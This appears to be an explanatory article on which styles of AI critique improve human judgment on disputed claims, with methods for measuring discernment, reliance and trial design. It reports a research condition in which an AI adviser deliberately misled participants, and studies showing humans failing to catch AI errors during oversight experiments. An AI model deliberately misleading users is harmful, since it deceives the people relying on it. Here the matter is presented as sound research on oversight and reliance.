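# Which styles of AI critique improve human judgment on contested claims

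## Five ways an AI can criticise a claim

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. People ask these assistants whether disputed claims about vaccines, elections or crime are true. An assistant can reply with a verdict, trace the claim to its sources, state the best case for the other side, argue against whatever the user believes, or ask questions. A critique style is the way an assistant examines a claim, as distinct from the facts it has available. Experiments can test whether one style leaves people with better judgment than another.

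Many people already ask chatbots to check claims. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 24% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in March 2026 said they use chatbots to fact-check things they have seen online or heard. Surveys about a single election find lower figures. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported an October Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information on the midterms. Of that 8%, 71% were checking the accuracy of something they had heard or read, or roughly 6% of all adults, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). In Britain, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, estimated that 13% of eligible voters had sought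 political information from a chatbot around the 2024 general election. On the social network X, where users can tag the chatbot Grok under any post, asking it "is this true?" has become routine.

### A claim about masks

One disputed claim can illustrate all five styles: homemade cloth masks block aerosols (particles fine enough to float in air) less well than surgical masks. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) use it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* as a case where correctly believing that masks work in general doesn't tell a person the answer to a specific question.

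Most of the literature supports the claim. A 2020 review of 19 studies, *Effectiveness of Cloth Masks for Protection Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus*, found that cloth generally filters less well than medical masks and that materials vary widely. The systematic review *Conservation Practices for Personal Protective Equipment* reached a similar conclusion and includes an experiment in which cloth masks were half as effective as surgical ones.

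Fit complicates this, though. In *Measuring the fitted filtration efficiency of cloth masks, medical masks and respirators*, Tomkins, Dulai and colleagues (2025) counted particles inside and outside masks while people wore them. A well-fitting two-layer cotton mask stopped 47–55% of small particles. Medical masks certified to level 1, the lower of the two grades tested, stopped 52–60%, and level 3 masks stopped 60–77%. The material of a medical mask catches more than 95%, but air leaks around the edges, and the cotton mask's better seal made up for its poorer material. Only four people wore the masks in that comparison, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, answering only "true" leaves out the effect of fit, which a mask-wearer would want to know about.

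### The five styles

Fact-checking means stating whether a claim is true, with evidence for that verdict.

> A fact-checking critique might read, "This is mostly true. The material in surgical masks filters better than cloth, and most studies find that homemade masks let more particles through. The difference can nearly disappear when the masks are worn, because surgical masks leak at the edges and a well-fitting cotton mask leaks less."

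In fact-checking, the assistant gives the user a conclusion and a reason for it, leaving the user little to do except decide whether to believe it. The assistant therefore has to be right and sound only as sure as the evidence allows. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a post gets the main fact about a new version of the Python programming language right but a technical detail wrong, and the assistant confirms the whole post. A user who trusts that reply becomes surer of a partly false claim. A confident verdict encourages this kind of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In a conversational variant of fact-checking called tailored rebuttal, the assistant chooses evidence that addresses the particular user's stated reasons.

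Source-tracing means showing where a claim and its evidence come from, so that the user can check them.

> An AI tracing the claim's sources might write, "Several reviews behind this claim cite a trial among health workers in Vietnam, but that trial counted infections, not particles, and some of its comparison group also wore cloth masks. For filtration, the measurements on worn masks that Tomkins and colleagues published in 2025 are a better place to start, though few people took part."

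Here the AI points the user to the evidence, and the user must read and weigh it. Doing so can reveal problems that a verdict hides. *Effectiveness of Cloth Masks* and *Conservation Practices* both rely on the Vietnamese trial, and the scoping review *Efficacy and Use of Cloth Masks* describes what appears to be the same one, warning that its mixed comparison group makes the result hard to interpret. The three reviews are therefore not independent confirmations, and the researchers who ran the trial also wrote one of them. This style of critique helps only if the sources exist, support what the assistant attributes to them, and are not a lopsided selection, and if the user has time to read them. Some users are interested in checking sources. In the Reuters Institute survey covered in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, 33% of people who get news from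 chatbots use them to check how reliable a news source is.

Steelmanning means stating the strongest honest case for a position one is not defending. It is the reverse of attacking a straw man.

> An AI using steelmanning might write: "The best case against the claim is that a filter only works on air that passes through it, and a well-designed cotton mask seals better than a loose surgical one. When people wore these cotton masks, the masks stopped about half of all fine particles, roughly as many as basic surgical masks did."

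A steelman gives the user an argument they may never have seen made well, which they must weigh against the case for the claim, which the reply leaves out. The assistant must be able to build the argument from true premises and must make clear that presenting the best case for a position is not endorsing it. It must also handle positions that have no good case. The strongest honest argument for a flat Earth is weak, and a steelman that makes it look strong is dishonest. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, calls for them to give the best case for "most viewpoints" when a user asks, and the word "most" allows for positions that have no good case.

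Devil's advocacy means arguing against the current view because the role demands it, whatever the arguer believes.

> An AI playing devil's advocate might tell a user who accepts the claim, "I'll take the other side. In one laboratory test, homemade masks with layers of kitchen paper stopped about 95% of airborne flu virus, while surgical masks stopped about 97%. You are relying on an average that includes badly made cloth masks, and a well-made one could work as well as a mask you would buy."

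A devil's advocate argues against whatever the user believes, whereas a steelman of the case for cloth masks is the same whoever asks for it. The two can look identical here, but if the user had doubted the claim, the devil's advocate would have argued for surgical masks. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, describe the usual design as one in which the AI supplies counter-evidence to the person's initial decision without revealing a decision of its own. The user then has to answer the objection or accept it.

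The objection is useful only if the assistant has understood what the user thinks, the facts are true, and the user knows that the assistant was assigned to disagree. If the user does not know this, devil's advocacy starts to become deceptive. Sabouri and colleagues tested a style they call Intentional Misleading, which they compare to devil's advocacy. For the false claim that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, the adviser mentioned that the production company is based in Hollywood. Participants did not know in advance that this adviser was trying to confuse them. Devil's advocacy also differs from authentic dissent, which comes from someone who holds the opposing view. An assistant that contradicts a user because it assesses the evidence differently is fact-checking.

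Socratic questioning means asking questions that lead the user to examine reasons and assumptions, without supplying the answer.

> An AI using Socratic questioning might ask, "Are you comparing two materials, or two masks as people wear them? How well does a very good filter work if air can leak around its edges?"

The user receives no conclusion and no figures, and does nearly all the work. This only helps if the assistant has found the gap in the user's reasoning and the user knows enough to fill it. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS, Sabouri and colleagues had their Socratic adviser ask "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", which is useful to someone who knows that Knight co-founded Nike but not to most other people. The questions also aren't neutral. The second one in the mask illustration clearly suggests an answer, and Tian and colleagues observe that the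 questions in such systems usually follow the AI's line of reasoning, not the user's. Some commercial products for students already use this format, including OpenAI's study mode and Google's Guided Learning.

The five illustrations differ in which facts they give the user, as well as in style. The fact-check states the finding about leaks, while the Socratic reply leaves the user to discover it. If people judge the mask claim better after the fact-check, the reason may be the information rather than the style. An experiment on style has to hold the facts constant, or at least record which facts each user received.

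### Real replies mix the styles

Outside experiments, assistants rarely keep to one style. The verdict dominates, and Sabouri and colleagues put that down to users' liking for convenient, direct answers, but other elements come attached. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected requests for verification that X users sent to Grok in January and February 2026, and had another language model classify the replies. Of Grok's answers, 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% gestured at unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% asserted a verdict with nothing behind it. So fewer than a third combined fact-checking with even the beginnings of source-tracing, and a bare link is a thin version of that. (For 20.0% of the posts that got an answer, Grok's verdict was itself "mixed", meaning partly true. That is a mixture of conclusions, not of styles, and the classifying model used the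 label more freely than human coders did.)

Older chatbots show similar combinations. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested several of them with questions about conspiracy theories. The typical reply described the theory, countered it with facts and often urged the user to consult verified sources. Perplexity most consistently included both the rebuttal and the advice to check sources. Microsoft Copilot often gave only the rebuttal, and ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo often gave only the advice.

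Developers mix some of these styles deliberately. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduces the company's rules for its models, says the models should help users reach their own best decisions. They should be objective by default, but should also explore other perspectives, clarify assumptions and offer critical feedback. Developers instil such habits partly through preference training, in which a model learns from the responses that people or automated graders prefer. Rahman and colleagues point out that this method is limited by people's ability to notice a model's errors. If raters can't tell whether a critique is sound, they will reward the one that pleases them.

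### Three kinds of contested claim

A contested claim is one that informed or motivated people disagree about, whether or not evidence has settled it. The reason they still disagree determines what counts as a good critique and as success.

Some claims are publicly disputed even though the evidence settles them, such as the claim that surgical-mask material filters better than ordinary cotton. Other claims are not yet settled. *Conservation Practices*, for instance, found too few studies to judge how well improvised protective equipment works against pathogens that spread by larger droplets or contaminated surfaces, so two careful readers of that literature could reasonably reach different tentative conclusions. Still other claims depend on values, such as the claim that a city should require masks on buses during a bad flu season. Facts about filtration matter, but people who agree on all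 the facts can still disagree about how much inconvenience a given reduction in illness is worth.

A single sentence can fall into more than one of these categories. "Cloth masks are worse than surgical masks" is settled if it refers to the materials. If it refers to masks as people wear them, the answer depends on the type of cloth mask and the grade of surgical mask. If it is advice about what to wear, cost and comfort also matter. An assistant can mislead with an accurate answer if it addresses the wrong version of the claim.

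"Improved judgment" has a plain meaning only for settled claims. These have a known correct answer, so judgment has improved if people move towards that answer and their confidence better matches how often they are right. Most experiments use settled claims because researchers need a correct answer to score people against. Rahman and colleagues drew their 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had labelled against scientific papers. Sabouri and colleagues used 40 general-knowledge claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

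Unsettled claims do not yet have a known answer against which to check a person's judgment. Researchers can wait for the answer if the claim is a forecast or a coming trial will settle it. Otherwise, they can measure judgment indirectly by testing whether the person can state the main evidence on each side and whether their confidence now reflects how weak that evidence is. By the second measure, a person who moves from 95% sure to 60% sure may have improved without changing sides.

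Questions of value need different substitute measures. One can check whether a person's view rests on true factual beliefs, whether they can describe the opposing view in terms its holders would accept, or whether they still endorse their own view after hearing the best objection. These measures are useful, but none shows that someone has reached the right answer about masks on buses, and a persuasive assistant could improve some of the scores while steering everyone to one side. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its document, asking for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics and for several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

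### Where the evidence comes from

Research on critique styles long predates chatbots and comes from three traditions that measure different things. One of these, debiasing research, aims to correct predictable errors in a person's reasoning, often by making them consider how they might be wrong. Tian and colleagues describe how this is done in medicine, through checklists and through guided reflection, in which clinicians list the supporting, opposing and missing evidence for several diagnoses. Debiasing research is most relevant to Socratic questioning and steelmanning.

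The main evidence on devil's advocacy comes from research on how committees and teams can reach better decisions through deliberation. Experimenters assign one member to oppose the group's favoured option, then compare the results with those of groups that have a real dissenter or none. Part of the effect is social, because a colleague who disagrees has a reputation at stake and will continue to work with the group. A chatbot playing the same role may not have the same influence.

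The newest tradition studies AI-assisted decisions, in which a person receives advice from an AI and makes the final call. It focuses on appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The tasks tend to have clear answers and low emotional stakes. Tian and colleagues, for example, had people predict house prices. A critique style that reduces overreliance on such tasks still needs to be tested on claims people care about. Rahman and colleagues came closer to such a test by recruiting both people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people with sceptical ones. Participants judged disputed claims while two AI advocates argued for opposite answers, a procedure that AI safety researchers call debate.

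## How to measure whether judgment improved

Researchers in these three traditions score judgment differently, and the choice of score can determine whether an assistant looks helpful. The crudest score, the number of people who changed their minds, can't show improvement because a language model can argue people into false beliefs as well as out of them.

### Belief in true and false claims

Many misinformation studies ask only whether people came to believe false claims less. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, object that a person who distrusts everything would do very well on such a test. They recommend showing people a mixture of true and false claims and calculating discernment, which is how much more a person believes the true ones:

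> discernment = mean belief in true claims − mean belief in false claims

Studies can measure belief as a rating on a scale or as the percentage of claims that people accept. Suppose people initially accept 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. After using assistant A, they accept 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while after using assistant B, they accept 50% and 20%. Both assistants cut belief in false claims by 20 points, so a study that used only false claims would find no difference between them. But discernment, the gap between acceptance of true and false claims, rises from 30 to 40 points with A and stays at 30 with B, because B mainly made people more doubtful.

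| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| False claims accepted | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 40 points | 30 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.14 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Correct judgments if half the claims are true | 65% | 70% | 65% |
| Correct judgments if nine in ten are true | 69% | 62% | 53% |

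Even A makes people reject 10 more of every 100 true claims. If half of all claims are true, correct judgments still rise from 65% to 70%. If nine in ten are true, correct judgments fall from 69% to 62%, because most of the additional claims people reject are true. A improves overall accuracy only when fewer than two-thirds of claims are true. Guay and colleagues point out that true news is far more common on social media than false news. The claims people bring to a chatbot are probably false more often than the posts in an ordinary feed, but an assistant that does well in a test with equal numbers of true and false claims could still make judgment worse in use.

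Simple discernment gives equal weight to believing true claims and disbelieving false ones. Researchers who want a different weighting should announce it before the experiment. All researchers should report belief in true and false claims separately, because an intervention that makes people more credulous can change discernment by the same amount as one that makes them more suspicious.

### Separating ability from doubt

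Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, offers a way to separate the ability to tell true from false from a general readiness to accept claims. It calls accepting a true claim a hit and accepting a false claim a false alarm. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two numbers then describe a person's judgments:

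> sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)
>
> response criterion: c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A d′ of zero means that the person accepts false claims as often as true ones. A positive c means that the person leans towards answering "false", and a negative c means that they lean towards "true". *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students* applies this convention to statements about the brain and reports a mean d′ of 0.99 for psychology students and 0.74 for trainee teachers.

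In the worked example, c rises with both assistants, so both made people more doubtful. Only A also raised sensitivity by much, from 0.78 to 1.09. That would be a large gain compared with those from real interventions. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, the median d′ was 0.25 without any tips and 0.40 with the most effective ones. Assistant B's d′ rises from 0.78 to 0.84 even though discernment in percentage points doesn't change. The two measures differ slightly because, on the normal curve, a fall from 40% to 20% is a slightly larger step than a fall from 70% to 50%.

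Some online games try to inoculate players against misinformation by teaching them manipulative techniques, and players accept fewer false headlines afterwards. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* (Gawronski, Nahon and Ng) cites a reanalysis which found that the games raised players' threshold for accepting any headline, true or false, but did not raise their sensitivity, which is the ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

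People rating headlines can also change how they use the scale without changing their view of the headlines. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, compare this to marking essays. After moving from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where it was nearer 62%, Higham had to give lower marks without thinking any worse of the essays. The paper models raters who tell true from false equally well but use a seven-point scale differently. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims is 1.00 point when they spread their ratings across the scale, and 2.18 when they mostly choose 1 or 7. An assistant that delivers confident verdicts could therefore appear to double people's discernment just by pushing their ratings towards the ends of the scale.

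Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, with each point on the scale used in turn as the cut-off for "accept". AUC equals the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC varied by only 0.019 across the modelled raters.

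The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a briefing that taught people the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims and reminded them that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false. On a seven-point scale, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points larger among people who received the briefing than among those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. AUC, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, rose from 76% to 80%, which was narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The gap was the preregistered main outcome, so the cautious reading is that the average benefit remains unproven.

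### Scoring confidence

People rarely hold a belief as a plain yes or no. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a stated probability:

> Brier score = (p − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a person gives to a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 95% sure of a false claim scores 0.90, and someone who is 60% sure of it scores 0.36, whereas a count of right and wrong answers would treat the two alike.

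People also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a person thinks a claim is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding up to certainty gives a worse 0.30. The score alone doesn't show whether a poor result comes from ignorance or from misplaced confidence, so researchers also check calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the person is right. For example, about 80% of the claims someone rates 80% likely should be true. Calibration isn't enough by itself either, because if half the claims in a set are true, a person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

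Confidence and accuracy can change separately. In a small experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people were given visual puzzles, then shown an AI's answer, and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, while mean confidence barely changed. The explanation then raised mean confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. Points on a five-point scale don't translate into probabilities, so researchers who want to calculate Brier scores have to ask for percentages.

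### Reversals and reliance

An average can also hide people who got worse. A harmful reversal is a change from a correct judgment to an incorrect one after the critique, and a beneficial reversal is the opposite. Each needs its own denominator:

> harmful reversal rate = correct judgments that became wrong ÷ all judgments that were correct at first
>
> beneficial reversal rate = wrong judgments that became correct ÷ all judgments that were wrong at first

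In the worked example, with 100 true and 100 false claims, A caused at least 10 harmful reversals, all on true claims, and at least 20 beneficial ones. B caused at least 20 of each. The real numbers could be much higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Counting them requires a record of each person's judgment on each claim before and after the critique.

When the AI recommends an answer, two further rates show whether people follow it at the right times. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions, which come from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

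> relative AI reliance = cases where the person ends up right ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
>
> relative self-reliance = cases where the person stays right ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A person who always copies the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who ignores the AI scores the reverse. Good judgment requires both to be high. A devil's advocate argues against the user's answer, so on a true-or-false claim its side is right exactly when the user is wrong. Relative AI reliance then equals the beneficial reversal rate, and relative self-reliance equals 100% minus the harmful reversal rate. Socratic questions recommend no answer, so only the reversal rates apply to them without further assumptions.

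Interventions often raise one of the two rates at the expense of the other. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult questions, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with uncertain words highlighted, and some with the final answer left for them to work out. These changes generally reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people use the advice less, even when it was good. On logic questions from a law-school entrance test, participants went from 36.0% correct to 46.1%. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between good and bad reliance, and only on the logic questions.

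Published rates are hard to compare because studies define them differently. Bo and colleagues include cases where a person who is already wrong rejects a different wrong answer as correct self-reliance, but Schemmer's definition excludes them. Cohen and colleagues use a stricter measure, error recovery, which requires the person to reject the AI's wrong answer and find the right one. Two older measures are looser and don't depend on whether the advice was good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes them as the "switch fraction", which is how often people adopt the AI's answer, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found no agreed set of measures. They also warn that asking users how much they trust an AI does not reveal whether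 they rely on it appropriately.

A score that combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong can also mislead. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers analyzed the two kinds of case separately, they found no evidence that explanations had helped people tell them apart.

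### A sound trial, step by step

Researchers start by choosing claims with known answers. About half should be true, so that participants can't score well by accepting or rejecting every claim. If the topic is political, half of the true claims and half of the false ones should favor each side, since Gawronski and colleagues show that people more easily accept claims that fit their views. The claims should also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also reworded questions so that participants could not find the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine.

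Each participant judges every claim and states a probability, reads the critique, and then judges again. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses this "judge-advisor" design, as do most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. Comparing the two judgments shows when participants reversed their answers. Bo and colleagues add that people who see the advice together with the question have less reason to think for themselves, which can inflate overreliance. But real users often consult a chatbot before they have formed a view, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it. A trial can estimate the effect of judging first by letting a randomly chosen group skip the first judgment.

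A trial can distinguish good judgment from obedience only if the AI is sometimes wrong. Bo and colleagues prepared correct and incorrect advice for each logic question and chose between them at random, so the same question could test whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Cohen and colleagues instead selected puzzles that their models had actually attempted, with six right and four wrong out of ten. These errors are more natural, but they fall on different, perhaps harder, questions than the correct answers do. Researchers comparing critique styles also have to decide in advance what counts as an error in each style. A fact-check can give the wrong verdict, a source-tracing reply might cite a paper that doesn't support the claim, and a Socratic question might lead towards a false conclusion.

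If the AI's advice is right half the time, researchers get equal amounts of data on right and wrong advice. However, Recchia and colleagues argue that an even split removes a danger they wanted to study, that people stop checking a system they know is usually right. They used answers that were correct 75% of the time and told participants that the AI was right most of the time, but not always. A trial with enough participants can include both error rates.

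Control groups then help isolate the effect of the critique style. One group should judge the claims twice without help, because a second look alone may change some answers. Another should read the same facts as static text, to hold the information constant. A third should use an ordinary search engine, as many people would without a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues made this comparison for political knowledge.

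The puzzle and logic experiments by Cohen and colleagues show why AI explanations should be compared with the AI's answer alone, as well as with no AI. On the visual puzzles, people without AI got 24.6% right, and those with various kinds of AI support got 53.5–60.5%. People who saw only the AI's answer did about as well as those who saw explanations, so a comparison with no AI alone would have credited the explanations for the improvement. On the logic questions, explanations did help. People got 72.5% right with them and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone.

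A useful benchmark that requires no extra data collection is the score a person would get by always accepting the AI's answer. If people working with the assistant score below it, their own judgment has made the results worse.

Participants should judge new claims of similar difficulty some time later, without the assistant, since help can leave people less able to judge alone. Immediate scores can't show whether people reason better or are only repeating the assistant's answers. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) partly followed this approach by measuring discernment again in a second wave, with six news posts in place of the original four. Some participants always drop out before a delayed test, so researchers need to check whether dropout rates differed between critique styles.

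Before recruiting anyone, the researchers calculate how many people they need. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate formula is:

> people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If individual discernment scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the 10-point difference between assistants A and B takes about 98 people per group. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 392, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. The same arithmetic helps interpret null results. Guo and colleagues estimated that their briefing had an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which would take roughly 700 people per group to detect. They had about 150, so they would probably have missed an effect of that size.

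More complicated designs require simulation. Recchia and colleagues estimated from simulations of their experiment that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions. But many answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, and a few unusual claims can strongly affect a result. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) therefore keeps a separate score for each claim, so that the analysis can distinguish differences between people from differences between claims. This was especially necessary because the study had only six claims and its Indian participants saw only two or three of them.

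### When users answer what they know and defer on the rest

Researchers can meet several of these standards and still credit people with a skill they never used. The clearest example comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems more capable than they are. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants described cross-examining the model, and the team suggested that such strategies had contributed to the improvement.

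Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that conversations about MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, were shorter when they ended in a correct answer. People sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that ended correctly and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong answer. They did best when they sent no messages. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

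If cross-examination had produced the gains, we would expect longer conversations to have gone better. The reanalysis proposes that people used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they could and accepting the model's answers to the rest. For example, suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a total score of 55%. The model gets 70% right, on both the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest, the pair scores 82%, better than either alone, even though the person hasn't caught a single error on an unfamiliar question.

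The transcripts don't prove that this happened. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. In the experiment's other task, participants answered questions about a long story they had no time to read in full, and message counts had no significant relationship with accuracy. That fits the proposed explanation, since few people could have known those answers beforehand, but the explanation doesn't account for the gains on that task. Still, the possibility undermines the original result as evidence for oversight, because the strategy would offer no protection on the questions where people need to check the AI, and those questions become more common as models become more capable than their users.

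The same team's new experiments found little sign that people successfully checked the AI's answers. In a preliminary study with 192 people, the model alone was right 75% of the time, and people chatting with it were right 69% of the time. In the main study, people had about 20 minutes to research each question online. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Half the participants also received the AI's suggestions on what to investigate. Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%.

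People moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, so their research had some value. But on average they became more confident in its wrong answers after researching them. Several said they took finding nothing to contradict the AI as support for its answer. These participants were not experts, and specialists judged that only 39% of the AI's suggestions would help a layperson find the right answer. Better suggestions might have better results. Tests of a critique style should report results separately for claims that people could already judge and claims that they couldn't.

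### Claims without a known answer

Every measure so far needs a known answer. The substitutes for unsettled claims and questions of value each miss something.

One option is to test whether people can state their opponents' views accurately. Before and after a critique, a supporter of compulsory masks on buses might estimate what share of opponents believe that masks don't work. The researcher compares each estimate with a survey of opponents. If the supporter guesses 60% and the survey finds 25%, the error is 35 percentage points. Alternatively, the supporter writes the case against the rule, and opponents rate whether they would accept it as their own. A good score means that the person no longer misrepresents opponents' views, but not that they have weighed the opposing case or hold a better-founded view. An assistant could also raise the score just by reciting the survey.

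Forecasts make part of a dispute checkable. Participants might state the probability that a city's flu admissions will fall by at least 10% in the winter after it introduces a mask rule, and researchers can grade those forecasts in the spring using the Brier score. This works well for claims about consequences, but it is slow. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five, so researchers need many forecasts on separate events. Even accurate forecasts don't settle whether the mask rule is worthwhile.

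A third approach is to check whether people apply the same standards to both political sides. When researchers know which claims are true, they can measure this directly with signal detection. Suppose someone accepts 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones when the claims favour their own party, but 50% and 20% when they favour the other. Sensitivity (d′) is 0.84 in both cases, but the criterion (c) is −0.42 for claims that favour their own party and 0.42 for claims that favour the other. Gawronski and colleagues use this difference, here 0.84, to measure myside bias, the tendency to judge information by whether it fits one's beliefs. In the American study they describe, Democrats and Republicans were good at telling true political claims from false ones, but showed a very strong myside bias. A critique could therefore improve people's sensitivity without changing their myside bias, or the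 reverse.

Where no answer is known, researchers can't calculate c this way, but they can still test whether people judge both sides consistently. They can show half of the participants a study whose result favours one side and the other half an identical study with the result reversed, then compare how harshly each group judges the method. Consistency alone doesn't show good judgment, since a person who dismisses every study is perfectly even-handed. The materials must also be of matched quality, because when the evidence really does favour one side, accepting both sides' claims equally would be a mistake.

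Some researchers score whole groups. The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether people who agree about the considerations behind an issue also agree, to a similar degree, about what to do. The index doesn't require a correct answer, but groups that answer at random should score near zero. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026) tested corrections to the index on such groups. With a mild correction, they still scored 0.43 on average, which could pass for a modest level of reasoning. A stronger correction brought them close to zero, at −0.10, and an even stronger one lowered their score to −0.55. Researchers should test any new measure of reasoning on value questions with random answers before using it to compare assistants.

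### Simulated participants

Trials of this kind are expensive, so a researcher can instead have language models simulate the participants. The researcher gives the model a profile, such as a person's age, education and past survey answers, and asks it to respond as that person would. The bachelor's thesis *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults* (Ekşi, 2026) compared styles this way. It gave 159 simulated young adults a steelmanning, Socratic or neutral conversation partner to discuss whether individual lifestyle changes matter for the climate. The steelmanning partner shifted the personas away from the view that these changes matter, and the other two shifted them towards it. Ekşi writes that these results can't be generalised to people. The study also measured only opinion change, which doesn't show whether judgment improved.

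In a rare direct comparison, Guo and colleagues tested one briefing on both simulated and real participants, using claims from the same pool. Among personas played by GPT-4o-mini, the briefing widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 1.29 points. Among 749 real people, who were divided between this briefing and four comparison conditions, the estimate was 0.23 points and could have been due to chance. The simulation correctly predicted that the briefing would help more with unfamiliar claims, where the human gain was 0.42 points, but it greatly overestimated the average effect. Judged on the simulated results alone, the briefing would have looked like a major success.

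That exaggeration appears to be common. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on replacing participants with language models. In the largest comparison it discusses, of 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. A simulation that finds effects nearly everywhere is little use for deciding whether a critique style works. Models did worse on socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender, where the replication rate fell from 77% to 42%. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones. The method is therefore especially risky for contested claims, and the same caution applies to AI personas used to judge debates.

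A model that predicts individual answers accurately could still give a misleading trial result, because a trial estimates the difference between groups, and a small error that varies by group can distort that difference. If simulated people accept good arguments slightly more readily than real people do, every argumentative style will look better than it is. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a researcher could safely substitute models for people only by showing that such errors leave the estimate unchanged, and that anyone who could show this would hardly need the simulation. The researcher would also have to rule out that the experiment was in the model's training data.

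Simulated participants are more useful before the human trial. They can help rank a long list of possible designs, as long as researchers then test the promising ones on people. They can also expose bad questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) tests draft surveys on models and examines the reasoning the models generate to find questions that different demographic groups might understand differently.

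Models can also supplement a human sample, with a statistical correction. In a simple version, the researcher simulates a large group, including a random subset of people who also take part in reality, and subtracts the error found in that subset:

> corrected estimate = simulated average − (simulated average for the subset − human average for the subset)

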